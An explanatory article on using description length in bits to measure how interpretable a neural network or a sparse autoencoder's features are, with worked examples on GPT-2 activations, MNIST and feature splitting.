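# Description length as a measure of how interpretable a neural network is

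## What does it mean to measure interpretability in bits?

Interpretability research tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, how a trained neural network gets from its inputs to its outputs. Researchers regularly claim that one network is harder to understand than another, or that a new explanation of a network improves on an old one. Without a measurement, these claims rest on personal impressions. Several groups have proposed measuring interpretability by description length, the number of bits it takes to send something to a receiver under a code that sender and receiver agreed on beforehand. For a network, this is the length of the shortest message from which the receiver can work out what the network does, with a penalty for any mistakes the receiver still makes.

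A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters to reduce the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. After training, the parameters stay fixed, but the activations, which are the numbers the network computes while processing an input, differ from one input to the next. Anyone who has the network on a computer can read all of these numbers exactly, but there may be billions of them, and a complete list would leave most questions about the network unanswered. The older measure of a good explanation is sparsity, a count of how many parts are active or nonzero. It is easier to compute than description length and often, but not always, changes with it.

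### Code length and the two-part code

A code assigns a string of 0s and 1s to each message a sender might send. Suppose a weather report can be sun, cloud, rain or snow, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A code could assign these reports the strings 0, 10, 110 and 111. No string is the beginning of another, so the receiver always knows where one report stops and the next starts. The strings are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits long, and each length is minus the base-2 logarithm of the report's probability. A report takes 1.75 bits on average, compared with 2 bits for a code that gives all four the same length.

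The match between lengths and probabilities is general. By Kraft's inequality, which Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, use as their starting point, the lengths ℓ(x) of any code of this kind satisfy

Σ 2^(−ℓ(x)) ≤ 1,

and in the other direction any probability distribution Q yields a code in which message x takes −log₂ Q(x) bits, optimal to within one bit. Choosing a code and choosing a probability distribution therefore come to the same thing. A short string for one message has to come at the expense of longer strings for others.

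The receiver may not know the distribution. Wallace and Boulton (1968) met this problem in *An information measure for classification*, while looking for an objective way to tell a good classification from a bad one. To record the measurements of a collection of things, one can list them all directly, or describe a set of classes by their average properties and then give each thing's class and its deviations from the class average. Wallace and Boulton proposed that the best classification is the one that gives the briefest record of all the measurements. They included the description of the classes in the record because the receiver has no prior knowledge of them. If it were left out, every additional class would shorten the record, and nothing would limit the number of classes. For a class of n members with standard deviation σ, they found it best to state the average in steps of about σ√(12/n),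 because more precision would lengthen the class description by more than it shortened the rest of the record.

Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, applied the same idea to time series. The number of digits it takes to write down a series depends on the model that one assumes produced it, so the model with the shortest total description settles both how many parameters to use and what values they take. The approach now goes by the name of the minimum description length principle. In the notation of Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, one picks the hypothesis H that minimises

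L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits for the hypothesis and L(D|H) the number of bits for the data D once the receiver has the hypothesis. A message in this form is a two-part code: it first states a hypothesis and then the corrections the receiver needs to recover the data exactly. Grünwald's standard illustration is a curve through scattered points. A straight line takes few bits to state and leaves large deviations to write down. A polynomial of high enough degree passes through every point and leaves no deviations, but its coefficients take many bits. The shortest total usually falls at a fairly simple curve with a small error.

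### The network as data

One way to apply this scheme to neural networks is to treat the network as the hypothesis. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) considered a sender who must transmit the labels of a set of images to a receiver who already has the images. For MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, a uniform code, which treats all ten digits as equally likely, takes 199,000 bits. Sending a trained network first would take far more, since a million parameters at 32 bits each come to 32 million bits. Their better scheme, the prequential code, sends no parameters. The sender transmits a few labels with the uniform code, both sides train the same network on them in the same way, and the network's predictions shorten the code for the next batch. They repeat this until all the labels are sent. This reduced the MNIST labels to 4,100 bits, about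 a fiftieth of the uniform code. The result is relevant to why large networks can do well on images they were not trained on, but it does not make any network easier to understand. As Yang and colleagues point out, a prequential message spends all its bits on labels and none on parameters. The receiver ends up with an exact copy of the trained network but knows no more than the sender about how it works.

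Interpretability researchers treat the network's behaviour, or the numbers inside it, as the data and the explanation as the hypothesis. An explanation here is any statement from which a receiver can reconstruct, exactly or approximately, what a network or part of it does. Any difference between the reconstruction and the network is the unexplained error. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) express the description length of a network's behaviour as the length of the explanation, which they call complexity, plus the length of the behaviour given the explanation, which they call faithfulness. Faithfulness is the number of bits needed to correct the explanation until it matches the behaviour.

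This definition is so broad that the network counts as an explanation of itself. Sending all the parameters leaves no unexplained error, but it takes 32 million bits for the million-parameter network above. Nobody would count this as understanding, because the description is as long as the network itself. A useful explanation has to be much shorter than the network, and it will usually have some error as a result.

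### A network with 1,000 yes/no outputs

Suppose a network answers yes or no, and an investigator wants to explain its answers on 1,000 inputs to a receiver who already has those inputs. A table of the answers takes one bit per input, or 1,000 bits. Now suppose the investigator finds a rule that takes 50 bits to state and is wrong on 10 of the inputs. To recover the network's answers exactly, the receiver also needs to know which 10 answers to flip. There are C(1000,10), or about 2.6 × 10²³, ways to choose 10 inputs out of 1,000, so identifying them takes log₂(2.6 × 10²³) ≈ 78 bits. The rule and its corrections together take about 128 bits. A more accurate rule takes 120 bits to state and is wrong on only 2 inputs. Identifying those 2 takes about 19 bits, for a total of about 139.

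The receiver also needs the number of exceptions, which is between 0 and 1,000. Stating it adds about 10 bits to each rule, so the order of the rules does not change. For comparison, the table below includes the rule "always answer no", assuming that the network outputs yes for exactly half of the inputs.

| Explanation | Length in bits | Errors left | Bits to name the errors | Total, with the number of errors stated |
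|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of all answers | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| "Always answer no" | about 0 | 500 | 995 | 1,005 |
| Short rule | 50 | 10 | 78 | 138 |
| Longer rule | 120 | 2 | 19 | 149 |

The rule "always answer no" takes almost no bits to state, but it saves none overall because its corrections are as long as the table. The other two rules compress the network's behaviour about sevenfold. By this measure, the shorter of the two is the better explanation, although it is wrong five times as often as the longer one.

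That verdict depends on how many answers there are to explain. If the inputs double to 2,000 and both error rates stay the same, the short rule has 20 exceptions, which take 158 bits to name, and the longer rule has 4, which take 39. The totals are 208 and 159 bits, not counting the bits needed to state the number of exceptions. The longer rule now gives the shorter description, even though the network and both rules are unchanged.

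### Two ways to set the trade-off

Length and error can be used to choose between explanations in two ways. The first is to minimise their sum, as in the table. This needs no further decision from the investigator, because a bit of correction counts as much as a bit of explanation. The second is to set a tolerance, the largest unexplained error allowed, and look for the shortest explanation within it. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) uses the second approach. In its example, a sender wants to transmit a network's activations to a friend within some tolerance ε, and the minimal description length is the fewest bits that keep the loss below ε. The sender uses a sparse autoencoder, a model trained to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary.

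In the example, the short rule alone is the shortest explanation at a tolerance of 10 errors, with 50 bits. For tighter tolerances, the sender can also correct some of the short rule's errors. Correcting 5 of them takes 10 bits to state the number of corrections and 43 to name the inputs, which brings the total to 103 bits and leaves 5 errors. Correcting 8 brings the total to 124 bits and leaves 2 errors. The longer rule also leaves 2 errors but takes 120 bits, so it is the shortest explanation at a tolerance of 2. At a tolerance of zero, the short rule with all its corrections is the shortest again, at 138 bits.

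These figures trace a curve of length against error. The empty message has zero bits and leaves 500 errors. A 50-bit description removes 490 of them. After that, removing each further error takes between 6 and 20 bits, because what remains is close to a list of exceptions with no pattern to exploit. The network itself is far beyond the curve, with no error and millions of bits. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe the same range for a language model's computation on a single input, from short, simplified descriptions that include only the most important parts to long ones that recover the model's performance completely. They suggest training a function that would let an investigator choose a position in this range.

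Comparing two networks then means comparing their curves. If one curve is lower at every level of error, its network is more interpretable in this sense. But the curves may cross. For example, 80 bits might be enough to give all 1,000 of a second network's answers without error, while no explanation of it under 75 bits does better than guessing. At a tolerance of 10 errors, the first network is easier to explain, with 50 bits against at least 75. At a tolerance of zero, the second is easier, with 80 bits against 138. Quoting a single number for each network therefore means choosing a tolerance, explicitly or not.

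Gauderis and colleagues give a reason to prefer the tolerance to the sum. In ordinary statistics, the sum protects against explanations that fit noise in the data. A network has no such noise and its exact description is available, so one can treat length and error separately and let the user set the threshold. Another reason is that the total length of the corrections grows in proportion to the amount of behaviour one wants to reproduce, while the length of the network stays fixed. At a 1% error rate, the corrections take about 0.08 bits per answer, so after roughly 400 million answers the 50-bit rule with its corrections becomes longer than the 32-million-bit network. Unless an intermediate description has a smaller sum, minimizing the sum then means choosing the network itself, which is no explanation. The tolerance avoids this, but the mathematics doesn't determine what threshold to use.

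### What the count depends on

Most of what happens inside a network consists of real numbers, where an explanation is never simply right or wrong. To express its error in bits one needs a probability for each possible size of error. Wallace and Boulton used the normal distribution for continuous measurements. If a value x is recorded in steps of size δ, and the explanation predicts x̂ with a typical error of σ, the correction costs about

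log₂(σ√(2π)/δ) + (x − x̂)²/(2σ² ln 2) bits.

The value of σ therefore determines how many bits each unit of squared error adds to the message. If the sender adjusts σ to the size of the errors, halving the typical error shortens the message by one bit per recorded number. Recording the numbers more finely, with a smaller δ, lengthens the message by the same amount for every imperfect explanation. The choice of δ therefore matters only when comparing an imperfect explanation with the network itself, which needs no corrections.

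The length of the explanation is harder to pin down because it depends on the language used to state it. The short rule takes 50 bits in one language, but a sender and receiver who had expected the longer rule could have given that rule a one-bit name. Grünwald warns that L(H) for a fixed hypothesis can be very large under one code and quite short under another, which could make the procedure arbitrary. The lengths of the shortest programs for the same data in two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the data. But that constant could be a few hundred bits, which is too large to help when comparing lengths of 50 and 120 bits. Statisticians have since found codes that remove much of this arbitrariness for well-behaved families of curves, but explanations of networks don't form such a family. Gauderis and colleagues concede that the hypotheses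 could be any statement a human can interpret, so complexity depends on the interpreter's goals and prior knowledge. Choosing a code also doesn't settle whether a shorter message is easier for a person to understand.

We must also choose what to describe. Describing only the network's inputs and outputs is not enough, as Bushnaq and colleagues show with a deliberately worthless explanation. It has a separate component for every training input, which reproduces the network's output on that input and stays off on all others. This explanation matches the network perfectly on the training data, but one can build it without looking inside the network. It is a lookup table, like the 1,000-bit one above. Measuring length gives some protection against such explanations, since a table grows with every new input while a rule does not, but on a small enough set of inputs the table can still be the shortest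 exact message. Gauderis and colleagues therefore ask that the explanation's intermediate steps match the network's own, as well as its outputs.

Researchers disagree about which of a network's internals the message should describe. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, methods that learn sparse dictionaries are meant to find short descriptions of a network's activations, while their own method is meant to find short descriptions of the parameters that matter on each input. Other proposals measure the size of the smallest working part of a network, or the surprise that remains after an argument for why the network behaves as it does. Bushnaq and colleagues ultimately want to shorten the description of the computation itself, the sequence of nonlinear steps from input to output. They treat the length of the parameter description as a proxy for that, and they list finding a principled general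 measure of how simple a piece of computation is as an open problem.

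## How many bits does it take to describe a network's activations?

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In the small version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, each list has 768 numbers. Ayonrinde and colleagues apply description length to these activations. The simplest message would contain the 768 numbers themselves, but each number tends to respond to several unrelated things in the text, so the receiver would learn little from it. The researchers propose sending the output of a sparse autoencoder instead, and using the length of that message to decide which of several autoencoders explains the activations best.

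### From activations to features and back

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder multiplies the activation vector x by a matrix, adds an offset, and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero:

z = σ(W x + c).

The code z has D entries, one for each feature in the dictionary, and D is usually many times larger than the number of activations. The decoder rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum,

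x̂ = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z_D v_D + b,

where v₁ to v_D are the dictionary vectors and b is another fixed offset. L0 is the number of nonzero entries in z, averaged over tokens.

Suppose there are only two activations, with values (1.2, 1.7), and the dictionary holds the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder turns on only the third feature, with value 2, the decoder returns (1.2, 1.6), so the squared error is 0.01 and the L0 is 1. If it instead turns on the first two features, with values 1.2 and 1.7, the error is 0 and the L0 is 2.

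Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to keep the error and L0 low. L0 changes in jumps, so training cannot reduce it in small steps. Many researchers instead penalize the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in z. Others keep only the k largest entries for each token (TopK), or the largest entries across a batch of tokens (BatchTopK), which lets some tokens use more features than others. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) used a sparse autoencoder to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, a very small network of the type behind today's language models.

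Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) write in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* that current evaluations of sparse autoencoders cover only sparsity and squared error. The problem is that a wider dictionary usually allows a lower L0 at the same error. In the limit, every activation vector has its own dictionary entry and L0 is 1, which makes the autoencoder a lookup table.

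### The message and its length

In Ayonrinde and colleagues' scheme, the sender transmits the code z for every token and the decoder once. They compare this to sending a program's source code with the compiler needed to run it. The message contains no corrections, so any error within the tolerance remains.

For each active feature the receiver needs to know which feature it is, which takes log₂ D bits, and its value, which takes B bits. This gives an upper bound on the length per token:

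DL ≲ L0 (B + log₂ D).

A lower L0 shortens the message, and a wider dictionary lengthens it slightly, since each doubling of the dictionary size D adds one bit per active feature. With 25,000 features and 7 bits per value, each active feature takes 21.6 bits. Doubling the dictionary raises this to 22.6 bits, so the message still gets shorter if L0 falls from 65 to 62.

The bound charges the same for common and rare features. If the sender and receiver know how often each feature takes each value, a code with short strings for frequent values does better. Its average length is the entropy

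H = −Σᵢ Σ_α pᵢ(α) log₂ pᵢ(α),

where pᵢ(α) is the share of tokens on which feature i has the rounded value α, zero included. A feature that is active on 0.26% of tokens then needs only about 0.026 bits per token to say whether it is on.

The entropy formula adds up the cost feature by feature, even when some features tend to be active together. A code that exploited such dependencies would be shorter, and a nonlinear decoder might shorten the message further. Ayonrinde and colleagues exclude arbitrary nonlinear decoders on purpose. They require independent additivity, which means that each feature can be understood alone:

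e(z₁ + z₂ + …) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …,

where e(z) is the explanation of z. Their example in words is "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball", which combine into "the big blue bouncy ball". With 25,000 features there are 312 million pairs, and nobody could learn how each pair interacts. A linear decoder meets the requirement automatically, because a feature adds the same vector to the reconstruction whatever else is active. So do trees of features in which a child can be active only if its parent is.

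Without this condition, the shortest message would come from whichever compressor worked best, however opaque. The score therefore measures interpretability partly because the allowed codes are restricted, and the bit count does not supply that restriction. The restriction applies only to the decoder, so the later layers of the network may still combine the features in complicated ways. The message also doesn't include labels explaining what each of the 25,000 features means. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that, strictly, one would want a further step that turns the features into natural language.

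Description length and L0 measure different kinds of simplicity. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish parsimony, the number of entities an explanation posits, from conciseness, its length in bits. They warn that counting entities can treat a very simple object and a highly complex one as equals. L0 is such a count, so an active feature adds 1 to it whether the dictionary has 100 features or a million.

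To choose an autoencoder, Ayonrinde and colleagues go through five steps:

1. Set the tolerance, either as a squared error or as the network's own cross-entropy loss when the reconstructions replace the original activations.
2. Train a set of autoencoders, with different dictionary sizes and values of L0, that stay within the tolerance.
3. Round the feature values more and more coarsely until the error would exceed the tolerance.
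4. Compute the entropy of the rounded values for each autoencoder.
5. Pick the autoencoder with the lowest entropy.

### The GPT-2 figures

Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the bound to an open-source autoencoder for layer 8 of GPT-2, with L0 = 65 and D = 25,000, assuming B = 7 bits per value. This gives 65 × (7 + 14.6) ≈ 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 bits for sending all 768 activations at 7 bits each.

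The entropy version is shorter than the bound. If all 25,000 features were active equally often, each would be active for 0.26% of tokens, and stating which ones are active would take 652 bits. The 65 values add at most 455, for a total of 1,107. Unequal frequencies can only reduce the total.

At the sparse extreme, Ayonrinde and colleagues consider a dictionary with one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so D = 50,257¹²⁸ and log₂ D ≈ 1,999. They print a length of 13,993 bits per token, which is 7 × 1,999, but their formula adds the two terms, and with L0 = 1 it gives 7 + 1,999 = 2,006 bits. By the printed figure, this code is the longest of the three and ten times as long as the autoencoder's. With the corrected figure, it is shorter than sending the raw activations and only 1.4 times as long as the autoencoder's code.

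Ayonrinde and colleagues note that the comparison is slightly unfair, since the autoencoder explains 93% of the variance in the activations and the other two codes are lossless. Most of the apparent fourfold compression comes from accepting this error. To match the precision of the 5,376-bit message, the sender would also have to send the difference between each activation and its reconstruction. With 7% of the variance left, the typical difference is √0.07 ≈ 0.26 times the typical spread of the activations. At one bit per halving, sending the differences takes about 1.9 fewer bits for each of the 768 numbers than sending the raw activations, or 1,473 fewer in total, if the error shrinks in the same proportion everywhere. The complete message would take 1,405 + 5,376 − 1,473 = 5,308 bits by the bound, or about 5,010 by the entropy, which is only 1% to 7% shorter than the raw activations.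 The features can still be useful, but only codes with the same error tolerance can be compared.

### What the decoder costs

All these figures leave out the decoder. Ayonrinde and colleagues omit it because the sender transmits it only once, while the total length of the codes grows with the number of tokens. In the GPT-2 example, the decoder has 25,000 × 768 entries, which take about 134 million bits at 7 bits each. Over a million tokens, this adds 134 bits per token, a tenth of the length of the codes. Over a hundred million tokens, it adds about 1 bit per token. For fewer than about 34,000 tokens, sending the raw activations takes fewer bits than sending the decoder and the codes.

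When explaining a model's behaviour on a modest collection of texts, leaving out the decoder's bits matters most for comparisons between dictionaries of different widths. Going from 25,000 to 50,000 features adds 65 bits per token to the codes if L0 stays at 65, and 134 million bits to the decoder. For collections of up to about two million tokens, the decoder accounts for more than half of the added bits.

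Counting the decoder's bits also rules out lookup tables. Consider a dictionary with one entry for each activation vector that occurs in a hundred million tokens of text. Identifying an entry takes log₂(10⁸) ≈ 27 bits, and no value is needed because the coefficient is always 1. If only the codes are counted, this table's description is more than fifty times shorter than the autoencoder's. But each entry is a list of 768 numbers, and there is one entry per token, so the table adds 5,376 bits per token to the 27. One can drop the decoder as a constant only if the dictionary stays the same size as the data grow, and a lookup table grows with the data.

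| Code for the activations | Bits per token for the codes | Bits per token for the dictionary, over 100 million tokens | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, by the bound | 1,405 | about 1 | 7% of variance |
| Sparse autoencoder, by the entropy | at most 1,107 | about 1 | 7% of variance |
| All 768 activations | 5,376 | 0 | rounding only |
| One entry per possible text | 2,006 (printed as 13,993) | more than 10⁵⁹⁷ | rounding only |
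| One entry per activation vector in the data | 27 | 5,376 | rounding only |

### A test on handwritten digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues carried out the whole procedure in only one experiment, on the MNIST digits. They trained BatchTopK autoencoders on the images, typically for more than 1,000 passes through the data, and set the tolerance at a mean squared error of 0.0150. Rounding the feature values to about 5 bits changed the error by about 0.0001, roughly as much as it already varied between the autoencoders. The candidates therefore had nearly equal error and could be compared by description length.

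With a narrow dictionary and a high L0, the description length grew in proportion to L0, which suggests that most of the bits encoded feature values. The features were small fragments that could belong to many digits, and at the extreme they became diffuse patterns like those from principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. With a very wide dictionary and a low L0, the description was also long, because naming the active features took many bits. The features looked like whole digits, close to copies of training images. The description was shortest between these two settings, where the features were longer strokes that several digits could share.

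Strokes seem the sensible way to describe a handwritten digit, so the result is encouraging, but the evidence is thin. Ayonrinde and colleagues judged the features by looking at samples of them and report no ratings by other people. They tested only one small dataset of images with one tolerance. The experiment shows that the score can pick a sensible dictionary, but not that it does so for a network's activations.

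Omitting the decoder may matter here as well. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so each dictionary vector takes 3,920 bits at 5 bits per entry. A dictionary of 1,000 features, spread over 60,000 images, adds about 65 bits per image, roughly as much as four more active features. Counting the decoder would therefore favour narrower dictionaries, by an amount that depends on the widths compared.

The procedure only ranks already-trained autoencoders, so it will miss any shorter description outside that set. Training a large set for a big model takes a lot of compute. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest adding the entropy to the training objective, which would avoid the need for a large set, but they leave this to future work.

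### Earlier and later versions

The idea is older than sparse autoencoders for language models. *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (Ramirez and Sapiro, 2012) used minimum description length to choose between models, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Bricken, Batson and colleagues proposed to define features as "the simplest factorization of the activations". They wanted to know how many features a dictionary should have, since too few would miss some and too many would split a true feature into parts. They wrote the activations as a product of a sparse code and a dictionary, and measured the information in each matrix by sorting its entries into a 100-bin histogram and adding up the surprise of every entry.

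Bricken, Batson and colleagues tried this on synthetic data, where they knew the true number of features. They generated sparse vectors, projected them into 32 dimensions, and fitted dictionaries of different sizes. On a plot of error against total information, the curve bounced back when the dictionary reached the true number of features, and dictionaries of that size gave the best trade-offs between error and information. They wrote that similar bounces in real data would be significant evidence of "real features", but asked readers to treat the notes like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

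Ayonrinde and colleagues regard the minimum in their MNIST experiment as a similar bounce in non-synthetic data. It is weaker evidence than the synthetic result, because a minimum is likely whenever one part of a message shrinks as the dictionary widens and another part grows. The synthetic experiment was informative because its minimum was at the true number of features, which nobody knows for handwritten digits.

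No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to compute this score for autoencoders trained on a language model, though several papers use related quantities. Mencattini and colleagues also describe a sender and a receiver, but they measure the length of the message by L0 and assume that both already have the autoencoder's parameters. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses the L1 norm as the rate, but the L1 norm is not a number of bits, since halving every feature value and doubling every dictionary vector halves it without changing the reconstruction or the length of the message. The *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) converts hidden activations to binary values to estimate the entropy of a set of hidden states, and its estimates matched the known entropy of synthetic datasets.

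The nearest use of the score is on DINOv3, a network that processes images. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), co-written by two of the three researchers behind the original proposal, trains autoencoders that switch on whole blocks of dictionary vectors together, so one feature can be a plane or a small space instead of a single direction. The paper counts the bits for naming the active blocks, for the coordinates inside them, for the remaining error, and for a share of the dictionary. Grouping can shorten a message because the sender names each group once. Naming three separate features out of 25,000 takes 44 bits, while naming one block of three out of 8,333 takes 13. But the sender has to transmit all three coordinates even when one would do.

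All three of Fel and colleagues' designs described the activations more compactly than ordinary sparse autoencoders, and the concepts they found typically had two to four dimensions. Reconstruction error alone would favour ever larger blocks, so the researchers used description length to choose the block size. The score was meant for this kind of decision, but their work gives little evidence about whether the same would hold for text.

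### Which error should count

The procedure starts from a tolerance, which Ayonrinde and colleagues allow to be either a squared error or a loss in the network's performance. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) shows that this choice can change which autoencoder looks better. A linear readout is a weighted sum of the activations fitted to predict some quantity, such as whether a text is in French. Deshpande proves that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and L0 while each preserves a linear readout that the other damages.

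To test whether this matters in practice, Deshpande trained pairs of autoencoders on GPT-2's activations after block 8, with 16,384 features and a target L0 of 32. One of each pair minimised squared error as usual. The other was also penalised when readouts fitted to its reconstruction gave different predictions from readouts fitted to the original activations. Over three pairs, each trained on 100 million tokens, the penalty reduced this disagreement by 10.6% to 11.4%, and squared error fell by 0.06% to 0.31%.

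Deshpande does not estimate description lengths, and he leaves to future work a rate that includes feature names, values and the dictionary. The bound gives a rough idea of the lengths, though. At 7 bits per value, each active feature takes 21 bits. The ordinary autoencoders, which had an L0 of about 31, come to between 650 and 657 bits per token, and those with the penalty come to between 641 and 647. The two kinds differ little in squared error or description length.

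When Deshpande put the reconstructions back into GPT-2 and ran it on ordinary web text, the autoencoders with the penalty changed the model's next-token predictions 1% to 2.6% less than the ordinary ones did. But on a test in which the model has to choose the right one of two names, it was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points less accurate with the penalized autoencoders' reconstructions. Which autoencoder in a pair is better could therefore depend on whether one cares about ordinary text or the names, even though both use nearly the same number of bits. These results cover only one layer of one small model, but "the shortest explanation within tolerance" is still incomplete unless it specifies what the explanation has to preserve.

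Low error of any of these kinds does not guarantee that each feature stands for one concept. Mencattini and colleagues study a simplified model in which each concept is either present or absent and has its own direction, at right angles to the others. They show that if every feature stands for a single concept, the squared error plus L0 equals the average number of concepts present, so lowering L0 by one raises the squared error by one. A feature that combines two concepts does not follow this rule. If the two usually occur together, the feature can represent both with an L0 of 1, and the message needs one name and one value instead of two of each. The message is shorter, but when only one of the two concepts is present, the reader cannot tell which.

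## When do description length and sparsity disagree?

Researchers usually compare sparse autoencoders by plotting L0 against reconstruction error. They train each design at several values of L0 and consider the one with less error at the same L0 better. Neither axis accounts for how many features the dictionary has. Description length does, and it also depends on how often each feature is active, so it can rank the same autoencoders differently.

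### Why L0 favours wider dictionaries

Suppose that features A and B are each either on or off, and that the dictionary has a vector for each, v_A and v_B. On a token with both features, the autoencoder has to use both vectors. If we add a third vector, v_A + v_B, the autoencoder can use it alone on those tokens, so the error stays the same and L0 falls by the share of tokens that have both features. We can do the same for larger combinations. With n on/off features there are at most 2ⁿ combinations, and once each has its own vector, no token needs more than one active vector, so L0 is at most 1. Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that minimising L0 encourages wider and wider dictionaries until this happens. Comparing only autoencoders of the same width avoids the problem, but then the plot can't be used to choose the width.

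Description length is bounded by L0(B + log₂ D), where D is the dictionary size and B is the precision in bits per value. If both are fixed, a lower L0 always means a shorter message. With B fixed, the two measures can disagree only when D changes. At 7 bits per value, each active feature takes 21 bits in a dictionary of 16,384 features and 23 bits in one of 65,536, so the larger dictionary gives a shorter message only if L0 falls by more than 8.7%. If L0 falls from 50 to 48, the code becomes sparser but the description length rises from 1,050 to 1,104 bits.

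The connection also covers error. Under the normal code for corrections, a squared error of E costs E/(2σ² ln 2) bits. Adding this to the bound and multiplying the total by 2σ² ln 2 gives

E + λ L0, with λ = 2σ² ln 2 · (B + log₂ D).

This is squared error plus a penalty on L0, which many autoencoders are trained to reduce in some form. The researcher chooses the penalty weight λ freely when using sparsity alone, but under description length λ follows from the size of the errors, the precision of the values and the width of the dictionary.

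### Splitting a pair of features

Researchers call it feature splitting when several narrower features replace one feature as the dictionary grows. Ayonrinde and colleagues study a simple version, in which the autoencoder gives the combination of A and B its own feature. A sender who codes features one at a time needs an average of

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits to tell the receiver whether a feature with probability p is on. The plain dictionary, with one feature for A and one for B, takes H(p_A) + H(p_B) bits. The split dictionary has three features that never occur together: "A without B", "B without A" and "both". If both occur on a share p_AB of tokens, it takes

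H(p_A − p_AB) + H(p_B − p_AB) + H(p_AB)

bits and has an L0 of p_A + p_B − p_AB.

Let A and B each have probability 0.1. The plain dictionary, with one feature for each, has an L0 of 0.20 and takes 2 × 0.469 = 0.938 bits per token. If A and B are independent, they occur together on 1% of tokens. Splitting them into three features (A alone, B alone, and both together) lowers L0 to 0.19 but raises the description length to 0.4365 + 0.4365 + 0.0808 = 0.954 bits. If they occur together on 8% of tokens, splitting lowers L0 to 0.12 and the description length to 0.1414 + 0.1414 + 0.4022 = 0.685 bits. Splitting lowers L0 at any rate of co-occurrence above zero, but it lowers the description length only when A and B occur together on more than about 2.5% of tokens, a correlation of about 0.16.

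These features are only on or off. In a language model the sender also has to send a value for each active feature, which makes splitting more attractive. Suppose the tolerance is loose enough for one value to stand for both A and B when they occur together. In the independent case, the split dictionary then sends 0.01 fewer values per token. At 7 bits per value this saves 0.07 bits, more than four times what splitting adds to the on/off part of the message, so description length favours splitting even for independent features. If A and B vary in strength separately, one value cannot represent both, and splitting increases the error.

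### What a joint code changes

All these lengths are for a sender who codes each feature separately. Ayonrinde and colleagues do not work out the length when the sender codes A and B together. The sender then has four possible messages: neither feature, A only, B only, or both. With either dictionary, the receiver learns exactly which of the four applies, so an ideal code has the same length for both dictionaries. The table below lists this joint length alongside the previous figures.

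| How often A and B occur together | Dictionary | L0 | Bits, coded separately | Bits, coded jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens (independent) | Plain | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| 1% of tokens (independent) | Split | 0.19 | 0.954 | 0.938 |
| 8% of tokens | Plain | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.680 |
| 8% of tokens | Split | 0.12 | 0.685 | 0.680 |

The total correlation is the extra length needed to encode the features separately rather than jointly. It is zero when the features are statistically independent and positive otherwise. When two dictionaries carry the same information, compression alone gives no reason to prefer either, and choosing the one with the shorter separate encoding means choosing the one whose features are closer to independent.

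Features are coded separately because a joint code for 25,000 features would need a probability for each of up to 2^25,000 combinations, and because people read features one at a time, which is the reason for requiring independent additivity. But statistically independent features are not necessarily easy to understand. "Thunder" and "lightning" probably occur together often enough for a combined feature to shorten the message, although most readers would rather have two features. The ranking of dictionaries by description length therefore depends on the choice to code features separately, and anyone who rejects that choice can also reject the ranking.

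Mencattini and colleagues prove that requiring each feature to stand for a single concept can never lower the L0 needed to reach a given error, and that in their simplified model it raises L0 whenever the best unrestricted autoencoder mixes concepts. The size of the increase depends on how often concepts occur together. Description length with separate codes removes this penalty for weakly correlated on/off features, such as A and B when they are independent, but keeps it for strongly correlated ones.

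### Animals and birds

Features can also be related because one implies the other. Ayonrinde and colleagues take "animal" and "bird" as their example. Since every bird is an animal, an autoencoder with a low L0 will use two features that never occur together, "bird" and "animal other than a bird". With separate codes this takes H(p_A − p_B) + H(p_B) bits, where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of "animal" and "bird". A sender could instead arrange the features as a tree, by first sending whether "animal" is on and then sending "bird" only if it is. This takes

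H(p_A) + p_A H(p_B|A)

bits, where p_B|A is the share of animals that are birds.

Suppose "animal" has probability 0.25 and "bird" 0.05, so that a fifth of animals are birds. The table includes a third option that Ayonrinde and colleagues do not compare, in which the dictionary has the natural features "animal" and "bird" but the sender codes them separately.

| Dictionary and code | L0 | Bits per token |
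|---|---|---|
| "Animal" and "bird", coded separately | 0.30 | 1.098 |
| "Animal other than a bird" and "bird", coded separately | 0.25 | 1.008 |
| "Animal", then "bird" only if "animal" is on | 0.30 | 0.992 |

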